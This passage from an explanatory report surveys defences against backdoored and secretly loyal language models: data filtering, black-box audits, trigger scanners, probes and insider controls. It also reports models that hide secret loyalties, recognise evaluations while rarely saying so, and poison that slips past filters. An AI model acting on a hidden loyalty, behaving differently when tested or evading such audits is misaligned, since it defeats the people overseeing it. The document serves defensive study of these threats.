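An AI model can read all 50,000 examples and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. If it catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it returns about 45 true alarms and 500 false ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

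*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the poisoned share of the data, *c* is the share of poisoned examples the reader catches and *f* is the share of good examples it wrongly flags. When poison is this rare, *f* matters most. A reader that caught every poisoned example would still be right only once in eleven flags, while one that caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the good examples would be right nearly half the time.

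A manual check is practical even if only one in twelve flagged examples is poisoned. The 545 flagged examples would take about nine hours to read and would contain 45 of the 50 poisoned ones, whereas 545 random examples would probably contain one or none. The remaining five are probably too few for even a simple backdoor, judging by Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The employee could add ten times as much poison so that 50 examples went unflagged, but then nearly half of the flagged examples would be poisoned, and whoever checked them would almost certainly notice.

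### Filtering a very large dataset

The arithmetic is much less favourable to defenders in pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. They assume that a backdoor takes 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, an attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, for the same amount to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter removes 99%, about 29 million tokens are enough.

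The figure of 250 documents is uncertain for a model this large. Souly and colleagues' documents were also longer than Banerjee and Aarne assume. Using the longer length would raise the total to 420 million tokens, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A more important assumption is that the filter catches each poisoned document with the same probability, independently of the others. Real filters make systematic mistakes. A filter that misses one document of a certain kind will probably miss most others of that kind, so an attacker who knows its weaknesses may need hardly any extra poisoned documents. An insider is most likely to know these weaknesses, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep filter designs confidential.

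Filtering is also stronger than the tiny percentage makes it look. A backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents that get into the training data, so the filter forces an attacker to plant 250,000 instead of 250. It would remove 249,750 of them, and somebody who looked through the discarded text might discover the attack.

Whether they would discover it depends on the filter's false alarm rate, which Banerjee and Aarne assume is zero for simplicity. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of good text would discard a trillion tokens, or about 870 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. About one in 3,500 discarded documents would then be poisoned, and no team could check them all by hand. Banerjee and Aarne point out that losing so much good text would also make the model less capable. They list filtering trillions of tokens precisely as an open problem.

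They are more hopeful about narrower searches. A developer who worries mainly about insecure code, for instance, can look for examples that would teach a model to write it, and there may be few enough catastrophic behaviours to search for each one. Narrower searches suit a small specialised model particularly well, because its developer knows what the training examples should look like.

### How well does an AI reader do in practice?

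Lamerton and Roger tested whether an AI could spot the poisoned conversations used to train their secretly loyal models. They drew 100 conversations at random from each of several datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. In the sample from the dataset that was 12.5% poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned in the 6.25% sample, and one of the three in the 3.125% sample.

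The reader didn't obviously get worse as the poison became rarer. It gave two false alarms in every sample, and the true alarms fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The three samples together would be expected to contain about 22 poisoned conversations. The reader gave the top rating to nine, or roughly 40%, and wrongly gave it to about 2% of the good ones. At those rates, the cookery company would get about 20 true alarms and over 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in fifty would be real. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a handful of flags, but it shows how far the experiment is from the conditions a developer would face. Even the most diluted dataset had about 30 times the cookery company's share of poison.

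Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when a sample produces three flags, but with 1,000, someone has to decide which to pursue. The reader also had very general instructions, and a more specific question might have produced better results.

Their poisoned examples were also easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging extreme political acts. But fifty recipes that recommend the same brand of olive oil would each look normal. A reader would have to compare them to see the pattern, and a model that rates each one separately can't do that.

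Some poisoned data, such as the innocent-looking outputs that carry a trait in subliminal learning, contains nothing that even a careful reader would notice. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data, and cite research in which poison got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that such methods could defeat their AI reader. Subliminal learning may be an unreliable way to plant a backdoor, but a review that finds nothing is still evidence only against poison that a reader can recognise.

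### Questioning the model

If the data reveals nothing, or nobody has kept it, a developer can question the model itself in a black-box audit, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Lamerton and Roger ran black-box audits on their three main models, each of which was loyal to one politician, but only with users who held certain extreme views. They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge to find out how much an auditor must already know to discover the loyalty.

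They began with five fixed techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the first words of its answer, writing the first words of a supposedly private note in which it plans its answer, dropping the chat format so that it continues a piece of text, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each one three times, which gave 150 answers per model at each level. The table shows how many answers revealed the loyalty.

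| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | Best single technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden goals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 7 | 5 | 9 | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 7 | 20 | 25 | 33% |

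Auditors who knew the politician sometimes discovered the loyalty without knowing the condition, but those who knew the condition and not the politician discovered nothing. At levels 4 and 5, simply asking the model worked best. The untampered models never produced a positive result, so the positive results in the table were not just a model inventing a loyalty to please the questioner.

The zeros don't rule out that a model sometimes reveals its loyalty. If it did so in 2% of answers, a test of 150 answers would still miss it about 5% of the time. The scoring was also strict. Another language model had instructions to count an answer only if it made clear the politician, the condition and the behaviour, and Lamerton and Roger then rejected about a third of the answers it had flagged. An answer that revealed only the politician's name would not have counted, although a real auditor would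 have found it very interesting.

Even the low rates at level 4 can help a defender, who can easily ask more questions. If 3.3% of answers reveal the loyalty, as for the model with 7 billion weights, 100 answers have about a 97% chance of including at least one that does. This assumes that the answers are independent, but some prompts may never work however often an auditor repeats them. The loyalty was harder to find in three other models with 7 billion weights, which Lamerton and Roger trained on the diluted datasets. At level 4, only two of those models' 450 answers revealed it.

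### An auditor that can follow up

An auditor with a fixed list of questions can't follow up on a strange answer, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI auditor that invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model. They ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. Petri's scores mostly failed to separate the tampered models from the originals until level 5, when the auditor had full information.

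At that level, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the untampered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, probably because it was easy to prompt into extreme answers. An auditor comparing the two versions of the smallest model would have suspected the wrong one, which is a serious problem for audits that look for bad behaviour in small models.

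Comparing politicians worked better than comparing models. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the model with 7 billion weights, replacing the real beneficiary with each of four other politicians. The real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scales. With the fixed techniques, 18% of 50 answers pointed to the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for each of the others. An auditor who suspects the right person and the right condition can therefore get some confirmation. When the auditor knew only the person, Petri showed no meaningful difference between politicians.

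A defender could, in principle, test every plausible pair of name and condition. One essay on secret loyalties suggests 25 high-priority names. Testing each with 40 possible conditions, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 20,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 names would take 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can narrow it down first. A large company could perhaps afford the 20,000-conversation audit for an important model, but it would fail if the real condition was not on the list.

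Reading the data can narrow the search. An auditor who read a single poisoned conversation in Lamerton and Roger's data would learn both the politician and the kind of user involved, and so go straight from level 1 to level 5. This is a good reason to keep the data after training ends and to show it to the people who question the model. Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box audits probably need to be combined with data monitoring and audits of the weights.

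Their experiment has other limits besides the small samples. It covers one kind of loyalty in one family of models, and the loyalty was rather unreliable. Even when Petri created the right conditions, it appeared less often than in the researchers' own test conversations. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in only three of 300 Petri conversations. Some audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty didn't work in that conversation, not because the model hid it well. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more dependable. A more dependable loyalty would be more dangerous, but it might also be easier to confirm.

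### Could audits probably catch a secret loyalty?

In January 2026, before this experiment appeared, Forethought guessed that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in the models of the time, but this was a passing remark in what it called a rough research note. Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic. They expect black-box tests to find a constant political bias, but probably not a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty.

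Lamerton and Roger's results count against Forethought's guess if it covers every secret loyalty, but the conflict is limited. Forethought also says in the same note that loyalties with a password are very hard for audits to catch. It is most worried about a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time, which an auditor could notice in many conversations. Lamerton and Roger's models were loyal only in narrow circumstances. They passed the audits because those circumstances seldom arose, even though the models were small and not especially good at deception.

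A larger study supports the idea that breadth makes the difference. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom disclosed. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each version without being told what was wrong, and a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many scraps of text for the version being tested to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the most difficult quarter of the models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

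These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It reliably found behaviours that came up in everyday answers, such as flattery.

The behaviour most like a backdoor was always praising the work of researchers at Anthropic, because it depended on who the user was. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when Sheshadri and colleagues added a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With the tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

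This is encouraging because it means a model can sometimes reveal its trigger to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing at the first three levels. But they collected only 30 answers per model at each level, while the other tool could gather 100 at a time from varied starting points and let the investigator follow up.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes reached the wrong answer even when it had good evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for an eagerness to please. A more capable investigator would probably make fewer such mistakes.

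People with more access have also succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three that could examine the training data and weights found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these audits assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use, which has become less certain. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly recognised tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned the test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on what the model wrote would have badly underestimated how often it recognised a test.

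Anthropic has since looked for such suspicions in its models' internal activity. In 43% of automated audit conversations, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair because a model that suspects a test might behave better, behave worse or just word its answer differently.

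*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports the same trend in Chinese models, which went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Identifying a likely test is not a sign that a model has been tampered with, and it makes little difference to a simple backdoor, which depends only on its trigger. It matters much more for a loyalty that operates all the time. A black-box audit ought to find that kind most easily, but a model that can detect tests could stop acting on the loyalty until the test is over. Forethought qualified its guess with a similar warning that audits might stop working as models got better at keeping secrets.

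## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

A model that recognises a test can change its answers but not its weights, so a white-box audit examines the weights and the model's internal activity. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. If the cookery assistant treats a mention of a lighthouse differently from a mention of a kitchen, the difference must exist somewhere in those numbers before it appears in the answer.

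An auditor with the weights can also compare the model with its earlier checkpoints. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next shows which weights changed, but harmless fine-tuning also changes many weights, and the subtraction doesn't show what the changes do. Comparison becomes more useful once somebody has found a trigger. K2-Horizon has about 63 published checkpoints per model. An auditor could try the trigger on the middle checkpoint, rule out the half of the run where the backdoor can't have begun, and repeat. If a backdoor stays in place once the model has learned it, six tests would find the stretch of training that introduced it, which would narrow down the data and people to investigate.

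### Microsoft's scanner

Finding the trigger is much harder. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find triggers in open-weight models. The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

The method depends partly on memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. When they gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote something close to an example from its fine-tuning. They collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that most often had a close match among these outputs all contained the trigger.

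A trigger also changes a model's internal activity. Attention determines how much each word in a text influences the processing of later words. In the backdoored models, the words of the trigger attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as though the model were handling two separate texts. The trigger also made the output less random. Entropy measures this randomness. It is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if eight next words are equally likely, and zero if one word is certain. A backdoor with a fixed response pushes the entropy towards zero.

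The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Backdoors in other models were harder to activate, with no clear relation to model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words different from the trigger could activate a backdoor, so inexact triggers don't work only on Microsoft's models.

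The scanner uses these signs in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the suspect model, varying how the model chooses its words so that the outputs differ.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and extracts the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidate triggers, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
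4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*),

where *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate *x*, *H* is the entropy of the output (with adjustments for empty or repetitive answers), and *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

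Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made. The backdoor produced one fixed hostile sentence in 41 of the models, and the scanner detected 36 of those 41 (88%).

| Base model | Weights | Backdoored copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
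| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from a public download site | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five misses were in the two smallest kinds of model. In all three, the scanner picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger, but in two of them a person reading the candidates would have seen the hostile sentence and probably become suspicious. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner caught five of them, although in one case the trigger it produced looked nothing like the real one.

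The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row more than 5% of the time. As with reading training data, false alarms matter most when what you're looking for is rare. If one model in a thousand on a download site had a backdoor, only about one flag in twelve would be correct, even with a 1% false-alarm rate. Flags would be fairly easy to check, however, because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try.

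### What the scanner does not cover

The 88% figure applies to one kind of backdoor under favourable conditions. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned. By contrast, poisoned documents made up a tiny share of the data in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments. Nobody has shown that a model memorises such rare examples well enough for the scanner to extract them.

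Triggers that depend on a topic or situation are a bigger problem for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to a type of message instead of a set phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The scanner's second step extracts recurring phrases, so it is of little use when the trigger has none. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, which responded to a user's extreme views, pose the same problem.

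For the final step, the defender also needs some idea of what a payload looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for near-identical answers to unrelated questions in one set of models, and for a doubling of insecure code in the other. Neither check would detect a cooking assistant that recommended one brand of olive oil in varied, sensible prose. A defender could add a check for brand names, but only if they anticipated that kind of payload.

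Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss the hidden phrases some developers plant to prove a model is theirs, and that it can't examine a model available only through a company's servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could prepare for it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

Other methods cover some of these gaps. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a known payload to try to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a belief that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the payload, then identified the concepts those changes resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses further training to make a poisoned model describe its own trigger.

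*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a method that examines the weights without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models with fewer than 400 million weights, it ranked a token from the trigger first in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. One token may be enough to start an investigation, and sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In all eight models trained to defeat the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the model, but other tokens ranked above it overall. The existing rule would therefore have named the wrong token, though a better method could use the rankings from individual parts of the model to find the trigger.

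### Reading a model's activity with a probe

A linear probe detects one particular pattern in a model's activations. Suppose one layer of the cookery assistant produced only two numbers for each text. An auditor shows the assistant a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, followed by the answer "yes", and records (3, 1) from that layer. With the answer "no", the numbers are (1, 2). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1), which is the probe.

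To score a new message, the auditor multiplies its two numbers by 2 and −1 and adds the results. A question about bread that produces (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1. A question about breakfast in a lighthouse that produces (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7. If harmless messages normally score below 3, the auditor can flag the second message without knowing to look for lighthouses. The arithmetic is the same for a real layer, which produces thousands of numbers.

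Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They made one probe from just two texts, one in which the model said yes when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it said no. They then tested whether the probe could separate prompts that would activate the coding backdoor from those that would not. Its AUROC, the chance that a random activating prompt scores higher than a random non-activating one, was 99.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The same approach worked with other base models, with a different trigger and payload, and with backdoors planted in other ways.

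The probe reacted when the trigger appeared in coding questions but not when it appeared in other questions, which the model was going to answer normally. It therefore seems to have detected what the model was about to do, not just the words of the trigger. It also read only the prompt, so a company could in principle stop the answer before the model had written any of it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected the result was too good and ran several checks. As expected, the probe found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor. But probes made from questions unrelated to danger, where one answer was obviously false, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The backdoor was evidently so prominent in the model's activity that even a crude method could find it. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger accounted for the largest single difference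 there among coding questions.

This kind of probe is useful for monitoring a deployed model, not for inspecting one before release. It reacts when somebody sends the trigger, so an auditor who runs it on 10,000 ordinary prompts will learn little about a backdoor that none of them activates. The AUROC also doesn't show how often the probe would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, which depends on the threshold the company sets and on how closely its customers' messages resemble the test questions.

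### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to see?

MacDiarmid and colleagues said the signal might be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that simple probes may work on sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic a test.

As with the sleeper agents study itself, the doubt is more serious for deceptive alignment than for a backdoor that a person plants. A malicious developer has to plant the backdoor, so defenders benefit if fine-tuning on poisoned examples tends to leave a conspicuous trace. An insider might still evade detection if other ways of planting the backdoor don't leave the same trace, or if the insider can train the model to hide it. The sleeper agents experiment tested several ways of planting the backdoor, but not whether a model could be trained to hide it from a probe.

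Research on other backdoors gives mixed evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models processed triggers planted by fine-tuning largely separately from the rest of the prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors planted during pre-training that switched a model's output to another language, in models with 1 to 24 billion weights. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If each group had ten heads, about three to six would be in both. A backdoor that reuses the model's normal machinery may be harder to isolate than one with its own.

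*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity resemble its activity for harmless requests. A probe that checks this activity for signs of harmful requests might therefore miss the triggered request. The activity still differed greatly from that for the same request without the trigger, which would help a defender who could compare the two. But a company monitoring its users normally sees only the version they send.

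### Can auditors find a flaw they know nothing about?

Experiments in which the researchers know what they planted can't show how an audit would go in practice. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a blind test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. The training data included documents describing supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the finished model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

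In this contest, the three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and only the team without them failed. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. An investigator can use a feature linked to a suspicious answer to find the training documents that activate it.

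This is good evidence that greater access helps, but not that the weights alone would have been enough. The three teams had both the weights and the data, and the data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. The objective was also active in ordinary conversations, so the teams didn't have to find a trigger. A backdoor that appeared only in an unusual setting, such as a lighthouse, would have been a much harder test.

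Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench offers a better comparison of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped its AI investigator, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model. It also sometimes misinterpreted the evidence it had.

A newer method makes the clues easier to read by describing activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction.

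In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. That is encouraging for people who download models, since few developers publish their training data. The researchers have also released trained versions of the tool for popular open models. The tool's main weakness is that its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions. The descriptions became more informative with training, but two copies of the same model could in principle pass information to each other in wording that misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

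### What the TrojAI programme found

The longest official effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 with methods for detecting backdoors in finished models, on the assumption that buyers seldom see the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

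The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on smaller models when the tester had similar models for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would cause the bad behaviour. It takes much more computing power but remained more effective as models grew, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

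Trigger inversion is easiest for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. If an image classifier has ten categories, a tester can search for a small change that pushes almost any picture into each one. A language model has no such short list of outputs. It also has far more possible triggers than a tester could try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. Microsoft's scanner avoids searching them all by getting the model to generate candidate triggers.

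TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that association much like a planted trigger. These are real faults, but because they can arise by accident, a company investigating its own staff can't conclude from a working trigger alone that somebody put it there on purpose.

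Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model, and that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. This seems too pessimistic about small language models, because detection now often works for fixed triggers in models with up to 14 billion weights. The programme could begin work on language models only after Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and Microsoft published its scanner within two weeks of the final report. Their conclusion still seems right for triggers based on ideas or on the course of a conversation, which the report emphasises.

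### A backdoor that no test can find

Better tools may not solve the problem entirely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their scenario, a client pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier, and the firm wants to control the classifier's decisions later.

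The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns a client who can only query the classifier. A dishonest firm can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient method of querying it will find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The firm holds a secret key that lets it slightly change any input to get the decision it wants. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that let a computer verify who sent a message, and only someone with the secret key can produce them.

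A stronger result covers a client who has the full weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple learning methods, chiefly one called random Fourier features, in which a computer chooses part of the network at random and trains only the rest. Here undetectable means that for every efficient test,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to matter in practice. A test that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would also flag about 90% of honest ones, which makes it useless. This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers rely on closely related assumptions for encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers.

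The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every possible model, but it is much weaker evidence about the language models that people use. Random Fourier features are far simpler than a language model, in which training adjusts every layer. The result for queries is more general, but someone with the weights might notice the parts of the model that check the signature. Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built cryptographic backdoors into language models. Even a defender with the weights can't activate these backdoors, though this is a weaker property than being undetectable.

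No one appears to have proved whether a language model can have a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with its weights. The theorem also assumes an attacker who designs the backdoor and controls how the firm produces the model. An employee who adds poisoned examples to a dataset has to accept whatever backdoor results from training, and Microsoft's results show that it can be quite conspicuous. The theorem concerns only the finished model, so a company could still catch the employee adding the examples.

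A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. Instead of giving the model *x*, which might contain a trigger, the defender picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts. In arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, *x* + *r* is as random as *r* itself, so the model never receives the attacker's input. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever *x* contains. Doing this three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.1%.

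The proofs cover tasks where the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule, including linear and polynomial functions. Most of what people ask a language model for, such as cooking advice, follows no such rule. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to reword each message before the model sees it. That might remove a trigger that is a set phrase, but a trigger based on meaning would survive because rewording preserves the meaning. For language models, defenders have only experimental methods, such as Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoors, which come with no guarantee.

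### How reliable are the tools now?

White-box tools are better at confirming a backdoor than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a downloaded model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would reduce the chance to 0.12%. But if only a tenth of real backdoors are of a kind the scanner can catch, a clean result would reduce the chance only to 0.9%.

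The leading research teams have also scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models' written output shows less of their reasoning than it did. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text will miss more.

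Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey reports more success in translating internal activity into words, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that do this. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand. Anthropic built its tools for models whose training it controls and can investigate. Somebody who downloads a small model from a stranger has the weights, but usually not the training data, the earlier checkpoints or a team of specialists to interpret the results.

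## What would stop an insider in the training pipeline?

An auditor who receives only a finished model has to search for a trigger that could be almost anything. For the people who build the model, it is easier to restrict who can change the data and weights and to record every change. Suppose six people at the cookery company build a new version of its assistant, and any of them could be dishonest. One collects recipes and conversations, one writes the filters, one uses a larger model to generate extra examples, one runs the training, one tests the result and one puts it on the company's servers.

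### From the first recipe to the finished dataset

The collector could slip in examples that link lighthouses to rhymes. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a dataset. The software shows a colleague which examples a proposed change would add, alter or remove, and the change takes effect only after the colleague approves it from their own account. Each example includes its web address and collection time, so the colleague can compare it with the original page. The control fails if the colleague approves 5,000 new recipes after glancing at ten. An investigator could later see who approved the change, but the poisoned examples would already be in the dataset.

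Someone could also edit the data after approval. Write-once storage prevents this because it accepts new files but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted, so a correction is saved as a new version beside the original. The team can check that a file is unchanged by computing its hash, a short digital fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But write-once storage also preserves any poisoned recipes saved to it, and it doesn't help if the training program reads its data from somewhere else. The program should recompute the hash when it loads the data and stop if it doesn't match the approved hash.

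The person who writes the filters could loosen a rule or substitute a less accurate filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing for this by planting known bad examples. If the filter normally catches 90% of bad examples, it should catch about 45 of 50 planted ones, and it would catch fewer than 38 only about once in a thousand tests. The test won't expose a filter with one narrow gap unless some of the planted examples fall into that gap. The test is also worthless if the filter's author knows which examples were planted. A colleague should choose the examples, replace them regularly and, before training starts, remove any that the filter missed.

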